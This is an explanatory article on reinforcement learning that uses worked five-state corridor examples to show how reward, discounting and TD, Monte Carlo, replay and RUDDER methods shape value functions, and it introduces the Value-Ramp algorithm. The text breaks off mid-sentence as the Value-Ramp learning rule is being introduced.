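# Shapes of value functions and how reward travels back through time in reinforcement learning

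## Value functions, prediction errors and the shapes they take

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act from rewards rather than from examples of correct behaviour. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action, such as a point for winning a game or a penalty for a fall. Rewards often come late. A chess program, for example, may be rewarded only at the end of the game, forty moves after the move that decided it. Many agents therefore learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation, and use it to judge actions before the reward arrives.

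The values along a path to reward form a curve, and the shape of that curve affects what the agent does. If value climbs toward the goal, the agent has a reason to prefer a step forward to a step back, but if value is level, it has none. If value peaks before the goal, the agent may head for the peak and find no reward there. The designer's choices fix part of the shape, and learning determines the rest.

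### The basic quantities

At each step the agent is in a state s, such as the position of a robot's arm or the layout of a game board, and takes an action a. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The theory usually makes the Markov assumption, that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives most of the formulas that follow, which neuroscientists also use to model learning in animals.

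The return G is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards usually weighted less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. At γ = 1, there is no discounting.

The value function gives the expected return, that is, the average over everything that chance and the policy might bring. It comes in a version for states and a version for actions:

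V(s) = E[G | s]

Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a]

V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

Both depend on the agent's policy as well as on the environment. Jensen illustrates this with a small grid where reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, falling off a cliff gives −100, and every other step gives −1. If the agent moves at random, the squares beside the cliff have a low value even when they are close to the goal, because the agent often falls off. If it follows the best policy, every square has a high value, slightly higher nearer the goal.

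Because the return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, values at neighbouring states must fit together. The Bellman equation expresses this fit:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

The value of a state equals the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the state after it. An agent's estimates usually violate this equation at first, and the temporal-difference (TD) error measures by how much they do so on one actual step:

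δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error is positive when the step turned out better than the estimate at s and negative when it turned out worse. An update that moves V(s) toward r + γV(s′) is called a backup. Once the values are correct, individual errors can still be large, but they average to zero.

The advantage compares one action with the agent's average behaviour in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

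Many agents consist of an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates value and so judges them. A critic with adjustable parameters φ typically learns by reducing the squared TD error,

(r + γV_φ(s′) − V_φ(s))²

while the value of the next state stays fixed as the target. *Towards neural reinforcement learning for large deviations in nonequilibrium systems with memory* (2025), a physics paper on simulating rare events, adds such a critic to make the updates to the policy less noisy, and then uses the TD error itself to weight those updates. There is a good reason for the substitution. If V is correct, the average TD error after action a in state s is exactly the advantage of a.

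### Profiles of a five-state corridor

A value profile is the sequence of values at the successive states of one trajectory, meaning one run through the environment. The simplest case is a corridor of five states. The agent moves one state to the right at each step, receives a reward of 1 on leaving the last state, and the run ends there. With γ = 0.9 the last state is worth 1, the state before it 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the one before that 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so on back to the start. Other choices of reward and discount give the same corridor other profiles:

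| Task | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 at the end, γ = 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cost of 1 per step, no final reward, no discounting | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Reward 1 at the end, no discounting, no risk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward 1 at the end, no discounting, 10% risk of failure per step | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

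These are the correct values. An agent whose estimates all start at zero learns them gradually, beginning with the state nearest the reward.

Discounting produces an exponential curve. Each value is about 11% higher than the one before, so the rise per step grows from 0.073 at the start of the corridor to 0.1 at the end. A constant penalty per step produces a straight line, because each step closer to the exit leaves one fewer penalty to come. A final reward without discounting, penalties or risk produces a flat line, because the agent will collect the same reward from any state.

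The difference shows when the agent can also step backwards. Suppose it steps back once from state 3 and then walks on to the end. With discounting, that action has a Q of 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656 against a V of 0.81, an advantage of about −0.15. With a penalty of 1 per step, the advantage is −2, because the agent takes one step back and another to return. On the flat profile, the advantage is zero. An agent with a flat profile may eventually reach the end, but its values give it no reason to avoid extra steps, which is why designers often add a small penalty per step, as in Jensen's grid.

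The last row of the table has no discounting. Instead, each step, including the step out of state 5, carries a 10% chance that the run fails and gives no reward. The value of a state is the probability of getting through all the remaining steps, which is 0.9 from state 5, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from state 4, and 0.9⁵ = 0.590 from state 1. Every entry is 0.9 times the corresponding entry for discounting, so the shape is the same.

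This equivalence is general. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) treats discounting as the special case of a process that ends with a constant probability of 1 − γ at every step. A run then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, or ten steps at γ = 0.9. This average is a rough guide to the horizon, the number of steps over which reward counts or over which learning must carry it back. Jensen gives two other interpretations of γ. The agent may care more about reward that comes soon, or the designer may use discounting to make learning less noisy. He thinks this last interpretation fits best with the usual practice of testing trained agents without discounting. If so, the exponential curve in many trained agents is due more to the convenience of the learning method than to the task.

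The risky corridor also shows that value can be a probability. If success gives a reward of 1 and every other reward is 0, the undiscounted return is 1 on a successful run and 0 on a failed one, so its average is the probability of success. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) applies this to robotics. It scores the steps of a robot's candidate plans by a learned value, which it interprets as the probability of reaching a set of goal states before a set of failure states. This makes recordings of failed attempts useful training data alongside successful ones.

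### Peaks without reward

In all these profiles, value either rises toward the end of the corridor or stays level. A learned profile may instead have an unrewarded local maximum, which is a state valued above the average of the states that follow it, even though the agent collects no reward there (V(s) > E[V(s′)] and r = 0).

Suppose that in the discounted corridor the estimate at state 3 is wrongly 1.2 and the other estimates are correct. An agent in state 4 that picks the neighbour with the higher value will turn back, since state 3 has a higher estimate than state 5. If the agent steps from state 3 to state 4, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.39. As long as values are zero or more and γ is at most 1, an unrewarded step down from a peak always gives a negative error, and a backup then lowers the peak. The step from state 2 to state 3 gives a positive error, 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.729 = +0.35,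 so a backup there raises the estimate at state 2 above its correct value.

A peak in value at a reward is harmless. If the corridor gave its reward on leaving state 3 and nothing afterwards, the correct discounted profile would be 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0, 0. The reward of 1 exactly offsets the drop in value after state 3, so the TD error there is zero. *Learning with Value-Ramp* (2016) bases a learning rule on this distinction, under which only reward may sustain a local maximum.

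### When a correct value falls

When the environment or the policy is random, value can fall from one step to the next even if the estimates are correct. Suppose the agent moves left or right with equal probability through the same five states. Leaving at the right end gives a reward of 1, leaving at the left end gives 0, and there is no discounting. The correct value of each state is then the probability of leaving on the right, which from left to right is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. If the agent starts in the middle and steps left, the correct value falls from 0.5 to 0.33 without any reward. The middle state is not an unrewarded local maximum, because a step right would lead to 0.67, and the average of the two possible next values is 0.5. Distinguishing a false peak from bad luck or a bad move therefore requires averaging over many steps from the same state.

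Without discounting or intermediate reward, the Bellman equation reduces to V(s) = E[V(s′)], so the expected change in value is always zero at every step before the last. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. Value can still rise or fall on any given run. In the wandering example, runs that end in success have an average value of 0.56 after the first step, and runs that end in failure have 0.44. These averages move further apart until they reach 1 and 0. Because both outcomes are equally likely from the middle, the average over all runs stays at 0.5.

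The risky corridor behaves the same way. From state 4, worth 0.81, the agent moves to a value of 0.9 with probability 0.9 and to 0 with probability 0.1, which averages 0.81. A plot of value for only the runs that reached the end would leave out the sudden drops to zero in the failed runs. It would show a smooth rise, just as under discounting, and a researcher could easily conclude that value rises steadily on every run.

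The martingale property also matters for credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions contributed to a later reward. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that learn from a single signal of success or failure at the end of an attempt. In one simulated example, a robot loses its grip on a hammer early on, tries to pick it up again and runs out of time. A common training method penalizes every action in the failed attempt equally, including the attempt to recover. But an action's advantage is the expected change in the probability of success given that action, and for a sensible attempt at recovery it may well be positive. Similarly, the wandering agent's step from the middle to the right has an advantage of +1/6 even on a run that later leaves at the left end.

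Zhao and colleagues prove that dropping the penalty after a certain point leaves the average update unchanged if the later actions would have contributed nothing to it on average, for example because success has become impossible. In practice, they use a vision-language model to find the last visible error that the robot did not recover from, and they drop the penalty after it. On average over seven tasks, their robots succeeded more often than robots trained with the full penalty. However, the model picks the cut-off with hindsight, so the proof does not strictly cover the method they tested.

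With discounting, the Bellman equation for a step without reward becomes V(s) = γE[V(s′)], so the expected next value is V(s)/γ, about 11% higher than the current value at γ = 0.9. Value can still fall by chance on a particular run, but on average it now drifts upward. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, use this drift to prove properties of an agent's behaviour. They show that if reward comes only in a target set of states, and the agent is certain to reach that set, then the expected one-step change in value is strictly positive until it does. If the target is on average at most H steps away, the expected rise is at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1). For γ = 0.9 and H = 4 that is 0.073, which equals the rise between the first two states of the discounted corridor, where state 5 is the target.

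The proof subtracts V(s) from its highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). The difference is never negative, and until the agent reaches the target, it falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step. It cannot keep falling forever, so the agent must eventually reach the target. Abate and colleagues extended the argument to more complicated requirements, such as visiting one place again and again, and checked it on a small grid world where they could calculate the values exactly. A learned value function offers no such guarantee until someone has checked that its expected change has the right sign in the states that matter.

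### What the designer sets and what the agent learns

Designers normally influence the value function rather than write it, most directly by choosing the rewards, such as a final prize, a negative reward for each step or a penalty for failure. Sometimes they also choose a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and add its changes as extra reward for progress. The discount factor γ sets how steeply value falls with distance from a reward. A reward of 1 a hundred steps away adds about 0.00003 to the present value at γ = 0.9 and about 0.37 at γ = 0.99, so long tasks call for a γ close to 1, which makes the curve flatter.

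The designer also picks the starting values. If they are far too high, every action the agent tries brings less than estimated, so the TD errors are negative and the agent moves on to actions it has not yet tried. This can be a simple way to make the agent explore, but the effect fades as the estimates come down.

The choice of training target affects how much data each value estimate can use. A Monte Carlo estimate averages the returns of complete runs from a state, without using other value estimates. A TD backup adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next state. Cheikhi and Russo illustrate the difference with a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Few visitors click through to the checkout, and few of those go on to buy. The Monte Carlo estimate for a page is the share of its own visitors who bought something, so it depends on only a few sales. The TD estimate multiplies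 the page's click rate by the purchase rate at the checkout, and it can use visitors from all 100 pages to estimate the purchase rate.

In a simulated process 120 steps long, the mean squared error of TD was about five times smaller for the value of a state and up to 100 times smaller for the difference in value between two states. An agent needs these differences to choose between actions. But the pooling is only sound if all visitors at the checkout are alike. If some pages attract people who click and then rarely buy, the state "checkout" omits relevant information, the Markov assumption fails, and TD gives those pages too high a value.

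An agent learns values from experience, so their accuracy depends on that experience. On the cliff grid, Jensen trained an agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value. Late in training, its values resembled the correct ones along the route it used. It had not learned the values of distant squares that it rarely or never visited, although the reward, discount factor and learning rule were the same across the whole grid.

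## One reward at the end of a corridor: how learning carries it back

In the discounted corridor, the correct values rise from 0.656 at the first state to 1 at the last. An agent that starts with no knowledge has to learn these values from a single reward at the far end. How soon the reward affects the first state's value depends on the learning rule. Under the simplest rule, that value does not change until the agent's fifth walk through the corridor.

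### One-step TD in numbers

One-step TD learning makes one backup after every step. The agent calculates the TD error δ and moves the value of the state it has just left by a fraction of that error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The fraction α is the learning rate. At α = 0.5, each backup moves V(s) halfway to its target, r + γV(s′). In this example, γ = 0.9, all values start at 0, and an episode is one walk from state 1 to the exit.

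In episode 1, the TD error is 0 on the first four steps because there is no reward and all the values are still 0. The error on leaving state 5 is 1, so the value of state 5 rises to 0.5. In episode 2, the step from state 4 to state 5 has an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the value of state 4 rises to 0.225. In episode 3, the value of state 3 rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.101.

| After episode | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
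|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.137 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| 9 | 0.328 | 0.544 | 0.737 | 0.882 | 0.998 |
| Correct value | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward's influence moves back only one state per episode because the agent updates state 4 before state 5. The update to state 4 therefore uses state 5's value from the end of the previous episode.

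Each step back multiplies the first value by the learning rate and the discount factor, 0.5 × 0.9. A state k steps before the last one therefore receives its first value in episode k + 1, and that value is

0.5^(k+1) × 0.9^k

For state 1, where k = 4, this gives 0.021. For a state 20 steps before the last, it gives about 0.00000006 in episode 21.

The method learns faster than these tiny first values suggest, because later episodes add much more. After n episodes, the estimate k steps back equals its correct value, 0.9^k, times the probability of at least k + 1 heads in n tosses of a fair coin. This holds because each backup gives equal weight to the old estimate and the new target. The estimate therefore reaches half its correct value after 2k + 1 episodes, which is 9 episodes for state 1 (4 steps back) and 41 for a state 20 steps back. The number of episodes needed to get halfway grows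 only linearly with distance, even though the first value shrinks exponentially.

Partway through learning, the value curve is too steep, especially near the start. After five episodes, the value of state 2 is almost seven times that of state 1, when the correct ratio is 1.11. Inferring the discount factor from this curve would give far too low an estimate. But the curve never has a false peak, because states nearer the reward have higher values at every stage of learning.

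### Carrying the reward further in one episode

Several other rules bring the reward to earlier states within the first episode.

A Monte Carlo update happens after the episode ends and moves each state's value toward the return that followed that state. For state 1, that return is 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so the first update sets its value to 0.328.

An n-step return is a compromise. It adds up the next n rewards and then uses the estimated value of the state reached after them:

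r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

With n = 1 this is the one-step TD target. With n = 5 or more, every return extends to the exit, and the method is the same as Monte Carlo. With n = 2, the reward's influence moves back two states per episode and reaches state 1 in episode 3.

Eligibility traces spread each TD error over the states the agent has recently visited. The trace e(s) is a number for each state that fades with time since the last visit. Bailey and Mattar (2022), in *Predecessor Features*, give the standard rule, TD(λ). At every step the agent multiplies all traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and updates every state at once:

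V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s)

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the current state has a trace, which gives one-step TD, and λ = 1 gives a version of Monte Carlo that updates during the episode. At λ = 0.9 the trace of state 1 has decayed to 0.81⁴ = 0.43 when the agent collects the reward, so the value of state 1 rises by 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.215.

The agent can also store the episode and make the ordinary one-step backups afterwards, in reverse order. The value of state 5 rises to 0.5, the backup for state 4 then uses this new value, and so on back to the start.

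| Value after one episode | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two-step returns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| One-step TD, replayed in reverse | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.101 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| TD(λ), λ = 0.9 | 0.215 | 0.266 | 0.328 | 0.405 | 0.5 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.328 | 0.365 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Reverse replay gives each state the same first nonzero value as one-step TD, but in one episode rather than five. A second reverse pass raises the value of state 1 to 0.072, which one-step TD reaches only after episode 6. With a learning rate of 1, a single reverse pass would give the exact value of every state.

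Monte Carlo is the fastest method here. Each episode halves the remaining error in every state's value, so all five values are within 1% of correct after seven episodes, while one-step TD needs 19 to get state 1 that close. But this corridor favors Monte Carlo, because every episode is identical and the complete returns it learns from don't vary by chance.

### Bias, variance and shared experience

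The comparison is fairer in the risky corridor, where each step has a 10% chance of failure and there is no discounting. A learning target is biased if its average differs from the correct value. Its variance measures how much it scatters around its own average.

The Monte Carlo target for state 1 is 1 on a successful run and 0 on a failed one. Its average is 0.590, the correct value, so it is unbiased, but its variance is 0.242. The one-step TD target is the current estimate of state 2's value if the agent survives the step and 0 if it fails. Once that estimate reaches its correct value of 0.656, the target's variance is only 0.039. Early in learning, however, the estimate is still 0, so the target is always 0, with no variance but an error of 0.590.

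The other methods lie between these two. The two-step target has a variance of 0.082. In general, the bias of an n-step return is γⁿ times the average error in the estimates n steps ahead, so a larger n reduces the bias but adds variance from more chance events. TD(λ) in effect averages the returns for every n, with weights that fall by a factor of λ for each extra step, so raising λ also reduces bias and adds variance. Reverse replay uses the one-step target, so it has the same low variance. Its bias is smaller because the next state has just been updated, but replaying an episode adds no new information about how often the agent fails.

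A low-variance target does not by itself produce a better final estimate. Suppose the agent stores 1,000 runs through the risky corridor, all starting from state 1. Monte Carlo estimates the value of state 1 as the share of runs that reached the exit. TD, repeated on the stored runs until its values stop changing, multiplies the survival rates of the five steps. The runs that survive one step are the same runs that attempt the next, so the intermediate counts cancel and the two estimates are identical.

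The result changes if some runs start further along the corridor. A run that starts in state 3 provides evidence about how risky the last three steps are, but not about the first two. To estimate the value of state 1, TD can combine this evidence with the opening steps of other runs, while Monte Carlo uses only runs that visited state 1.

Cheikhi and Russo give an exact measure of this benefit. For each later state, they take the share of its visits that came from runs that had already passed through the state being valued. They average these shares, giving more weight to states that the agent often reaches and where the next step is uncertain. With a large dataset, this average equals the mean squared error of TD divided by that of Monte Carlo. If all runs start in state 1, every share is 1 and TD has no advantage. If the runs start equally often in each of the five states, the ratio for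 state 1 is 0.39.

Cheikhi and Russo also simulated 20-step tasks in which paths from different starting states stayed apart until a chosen step. TD's advantage shrank as the paths met later, and it vanished when they met only at the end. A state description that records too much history also reduces TD's advantage. In their web-shop example, if the state at the checkout includes which page the visitor came from, visitors from different pages never share a state, so TD cannot pool their data.

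The benefit is larger for the difference in value between two states because TD uses the same estimate for everything after their paths cross, so any error in that estimate cancels. TD's error therefore depends on how soon the paths cross, while Monte Carlo's error grows with the length of the whole task. These results assume that the agent reuses its stored data until the values settle. An agent that uses each step only once, as in the first table, may lose this advantage because it has made too few backups.

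### Why replay order matters

Reusing data became standard with the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned to play Atari video games in the mid-2010s. It stored its last million steps and sampled from them at random, using each step about eight times. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) asked how much faster an agent could learn if it replayed steps in a better order.

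"Prioritized Experience Replay" tests learning on the Blind Cliffwalk, a corridor of n states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, the wrong one ends the episode, and the only reward is 1 at the far end. The correct action alternates from state to state, so the agent cannot generalise. An agent that acts at random reaches the reward with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

Schaul and colleagues filled the memory with every possible sequence of actions, for corridors of 2 to 16 states. At 16 states the memory holds 131,070 steps, and exactly one of them contains the reward. They then trained two agents by Q-learning, a form of TD that learns action values and uses the value of the best action in the next state in its target. One agent drew steps uniformly at random. None of its updates could reflect the reward until it drew the rewarded step. After that, it still had to draw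 one of the two stored steps that led to the last state before the reward could travel further back. The other agent used an oracle that always picked the step whose update would most reduce the total error. It needed fewer updates than the first agent, by a factor that grew exponentially with the length of the corridor.

No real agent has such an oracle, because it requires the correct values. Schaul and colleagues replaced it with the size of the TD error when the agent last replayed each step. Always choosing the largest error greatly reduced the number of updates, but only if the starting values were random or too high. For example, if all values in the five-state corridor start at 0, every unrewarded step has a recorded error of 0. After the first backup at state 5, the error there is still 0.5. The step from state 4 has a true error of 0.45, but its recorded error stays at 0 until the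 agent replays it. The agent therefore keeps replaying the last step until its error is too small for the computer to represent.

One remedy is to choose steps at random, with higher probability for larger errors, so that every step has some chance of selection. The agent can also respond to a large error at one step by raising the priority of the step before it, because the earlier step's target has just changed. This moves replay backward from the reward, and Schaul and colleagues compare it to the reverse replay that neuroscientists have observed in rodents.

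Prioritizing replay by error biases value estimates in random environments. In the last state of the risky corridor, the agent succeeds 90% of the time, so the correct value is 0.9. At that value, a success has an error of 0.1 and a failure has an error of −0.9. If the agent replays each step in proportion to the size of its error, it replays each failure nine times as often as each success, and the estimate falls until it settles at 0.75. Schaul and colleagues reduce this bias by shrinking the updates for over-represented steps, and they apply the full correction only at the end of training.

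On Atari, prioritized replay improved DQN's score in 41 of 49 games. The median score rose from 48% to 106%, where 0% is random play and 100% is human play. However, each game's result came from a single training run.

Later papers continued to test methods on the Blind Cliffwalk. *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (2019) used it to compare its scheme with uniform, prioritized and oracle replay. *Improving Experience Replay with Successor Representation* (2021) multiplied each step's TD error by a "need" term, intended to favour states the agent is likely to visit again. Calculating this term required a pass through the entire memory for every sample, which was practical only because the corridor had about ten states.

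### RUDDER: paying the reward when the prediction changes

Better replay spreads value from the reward back to the start faster. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) tried to make this spreading unnecessary by moving the reward itself earlier.

They begin by analyzing how delay affects the two standard methods in finite tasks with a fixed policy. For TD, they show that the correction to an early estimate is exponentially small in the number of steps between it and the reward. The first values in the corridor, 0.5^(k+1) × 0.9^k, shrink in this way. They also state that TD needs exponentially many updates to remove the bias. That does not hold when the agent repeats a fixed path, since the estimate k steps back gets halfway to its final value in 2k + 1 episodes.

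For Monte Carlo, they split the variance of the return into the variance of the immediate reward, the variance caused by differences in the next state, and the average variance of everything after that. In the risky corridor, the last part accounts for 84% of the variance at state 1. They add that the number of states whose estimates a delayed reward affects can grow exponentially with the delay. Exponential growth requires branching paths, because in a corridor the number grows by only one per step. It also requires randomness in the rewards, the environment or the policy, since otherwise all returns from a state are the same.

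Their solution applies to tasks without discounting in which the whole reward comes at the end. For each step, the agent receives the change in expected return:

new reward at step t = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The first step receives Q(s₀, a₀) in full, and a final correction covers any difference between the last prediction and the actual reward. The redistributed rewards add up to the original return in every episode, so the best policy stays the same.

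The wandering agent's only reward is 1 for leaving on the right. If it starts in the middle and steps right three times, the original rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the redistributed rewards are 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167. If it steps right once and then left four times, it receives 0.667 followed by four rewards of −0.167, for a total of 0.

Without discounting or intermediate reward, value does not change on average from one step to the next, so the redistributed rewards that come after any step have an expected sum of zero. Under the same policy, every state after the first step therefore has a value of 0 in the new task, whereas the original values rose from 1/6 to 5/6. The agent can judge an action by averaging the reward that immediately follows it. In general, this average differs from the original Q by an amount that depends only on the state, so the comparison between actions is unchanged.

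The formula requires the Q-values the agent is trying to learn, so RUDDER estimates them by ordinary supervised learning. It uses complete episodes to train an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that can store information from earlier in a sequence, to predict the final return at every step. The change in the prediction from one step to the next becomes the reward. Because the network trains on actual returns, its learning does not depend on value moving back one state at a time. Poor predictions do not change the best policy, but they leave some expected reward in the future, which slows learning.

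Another problem is that the network could predict the reward from the final state alone and ignore the earlier action that led to it, because in a task that satisfies the Markov assumption, the final state contains everything needed for the prediction. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the network the differences between successive states and actions. For Atari, they use the difference between two video frames, together with the current frame.

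One of their test tasks, Trace-Back, places an agent on a 15 × 15 grid for 20 moves. If it moves up and then right, it loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end, for a total of 100. Any other opening earns 50 points immediately and nothing later. The remaining 18 moves are random and don't affect the return. The agent won't prefer the correct opening until its estimate of the delayed 150 points exceeds 100. On a fixed path of that length, one-step TD with a learning rate of 0.5 would need about 40 successful episodes to reach that estimate, but here the path is different nearly every time. With the ideal redistribution, the agent chooses between 100 and 50 points at the second move.

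Arjona-Medina and colleagues measured how many episodes each method took to reach 90% of the best expected return. Over 100 trials, RUDDER was significantly faster than TD methods with eligibility traces and than three forms of reward shaping (p < 10⁻¹⁷), and its lead grew exponentially with the delay. They had designed the task to expose the weaknesses of these alternatives, and they set λ to 0.9 throughout.

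The evidence from Atari is more mixed. "RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" compares a standard algorithm called PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 games, using three random seeds. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games but had the higher final score on only 29, just over half. The gains were clearest in four games chosen for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, which gives reward only at the end of an episode, RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. According to the paper, the network takes extra time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and can create misleading rewards of its own.

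Bailey and Mattar later left the reward in place and widened the eligibility trace instead. An ordinary trace credits only the states visited in the current episode. Their method learns the average trace for each state, so a TD error at one state updates every state that usually comes before it. In a simulated game in which a ball bounces down a 6 × 6 board toward a prize slot, the method reached the correct values sooner than TD(λ) at every setting they tried. It would have no advantage in a corridor with a single path, because the average trace and the actual trace are the same there.

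For a task that ends in success or failure, RUDDER's ideal reward is the change in the probability of success. The robot study by Zhao and colleagues uses the same quantity, and critics for text generation are meant to estimate it for each part of an answer.

### Which parts of a value function TD learns first

In the corridor, TD learns the states nearest the reward first. When paths branch and loop back, distance alone doesn't determine the order. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the order by splitting the value function's error into patterns across the states. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, μ, from the table of transition probabilities. If the error follows one pattern, the average error at the next state is μ times the error at the current one. A pattern with μ near 1 is smooth, because neighbouring states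 have similar errors. If μ is negative, the error tends to change sign at every step.

For an agent that stores a separate value for each state, the size of each pattern after training time t shrinks in proportion to

exp(−t(1 − γμ))

Under Monte Carlo, every pattern shrinks as exp(−t). TD therefore removes rough errors faster than Monte Carlo does, and smooth errors more slowly.

For the wandering agent, the smoothest error pattern is a single hump across the five states, with μ = 0.87. The roughest alternates between too high and too low, with μ = −0.87. Without discounting, TD removes the rough pattern about 14 times as fast as the hump, and it shrinks the hump about seven times more slowly than Monte Carlo does. A narrow false peak contains both kinds of error, so TD soon smooths its sharp edges, but a low, broad hump remains for much longer.

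The analysis works only if the transition probabilities allow this division into patterns. Those of the one-way corridor don't, so the formula can't explain the first table. The order in that table follows directly from the coin-toss rule.

Lyle and colleagues argue that learning rough patterns first can also make a neural network generalise less. Normally, an update at one state changes the values of similar states, which helps an agent generalise. If the network's early targets vary sharply between neighbouring states, it learns to treat those states separately. To test this, Lyle and colleagues measured how an update at each state affected predictions at others. In Atari games with frequent rewards, networks trained by TD came to behave more like lookup tables, while networks trained without any reward did not. On games with varied levels, they also trained fresh networks to copy fully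 trained agents. The copies were never trained on the early TD targets, and in several games they scored better than the originals on new levels.

The order depends on how the agent represents states. In *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023) studied agents that calculate value as a weighted sum of fixed features, such as signals that each respond to one area of a map. How fast such an agent learns a pattern depends on the transitions and on how strongly the features vary along that pattern. Features that overlap between neighbouring places can make smooth patterns quick to learn. When each state has its own feature and is visited equally often, the analysis gives the same order as that of Lyle and colleagues. In a simulated two-dimensional map, the agent learned the values faster when reward was spread over many places than when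 it was concentrated in a few. With the reward spread out, more of the value function lay in patterns that the agent could learn quickly with its features.

They also found that the error may stop falling before it reaches zero. Each batch of training runs is a random sample, and TD uses its own changing estimates as targets, so the values keep fluctuating. For small learning rates, the remaining error is proportional to

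αγ²/B

where B is the number of runs in each batch. A higher discount factor, which long tasks need, therefore raises this floor, in addition to the errors that accumulate when value has to travel back over thousands of steps. Larger batches lower the floor, as does reducing the learning rate during training, but if the rate falls too quickly, learning slows to a crawl before the values are accurate. Experiments on a standard task in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill showed the predicted dependence on learning rate and batch size. In both the theory and these experiments, the features and the policy stayed fixed. Most agents in practice change both as they learn, so the pattern of errors they must correct changes during training as well.

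## Value-Ramp: values that rise by a fixed step and peak only at reward

With TD learning, the shape of the value function follows from the rewards and discount factor that the designer chooses. In *Learning with Value-Ramp*, Ameloot and Van den Bussche instead started from the shape they wanted, a ramp that rises by the same amount at every step and peaks only at a reward, and looked for a learning rule that produces it. The resulting algorithm, Value-Ramp, uses only whole numbers and has no learning rate or discount factor. It is simple enough that they could prove how agents behave under it, even when the starting values contain false peaks.

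### Ramps in simulated neurons

The idea came from neuroscience. In *Reinforcement Learning Using a Continuous Time Actor-Critic Framework with Spiking Neurons*, Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2013) simulated an agent whose actor and critic were made of model neurons that send each other brief pulses. The firing rate of the critic neurons represented value, and their input came from simulated place cells, each of which fires when the agent is near a particular spot.

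In one test, the agent ran along a straight track to a reward and had no choices to make. The critic's value stayed around zero on the first run and rose briefly just before the reward on the second. On later runs the rise began earlier and earlier, and the average value over runs 30 to 50 closely matched the theoretical curve. Noise from the random firing hid any such movement in the TD error.

In another test, agents searched a square pool for a platform behind a U-shaped obstacle. One agent learned to take the western route from the southern starting point and never found the equally good eastern route. Its values therefore stayed lower in the south-east quarter than in the south-west, although the maze was symmetrical.

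Frémaux and colleagues used discounting, so their theoretical curve was exponential. They noted that it resembled ramps other researchers had recorded in animals. Ameloot and Van den Bussche kept the steady rise toward reward but made every step the same size.

### Two requirements and one rule

Value-Ramp stores a value V(s, a) for each action in each state. The value of a state, V[s], is the largest of its action values. All rewards R(s, a) are non-negative integers. The designer picks a step size K of at least 1.

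Suppose the agent keeps following a path through states s₁, s₂ and so on, and takes action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The values along the path should meet two requirements:

V(sᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ R(sⱼ, aⱼ) − (j − i + 1)K for every j ≥ i

V(sᵢ, aᵢ) ≤ max(V[sᵢ₊₁], R(sᵢ, aᵢ)) − K

Zero replaces any negative right-hand side. The first requirement makes value reflect every reward ahead, minus K for each action the agent needs to collect it. The second limits an action's value to the larger of its own reward and the next state's value, minus K. A state can therefore have a higher value than the next one only if the action between them earns a reward. Ameloot and Van den Bussche call any value that breaks the second requirement a violation. Without rewards, every positive value would need a higher one after it, and a task with finitely many states would eventually run out of higher values.

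The learning rule follows from these requirements. After each step, the agent calculates a change d and applies it to the action it has just taken:

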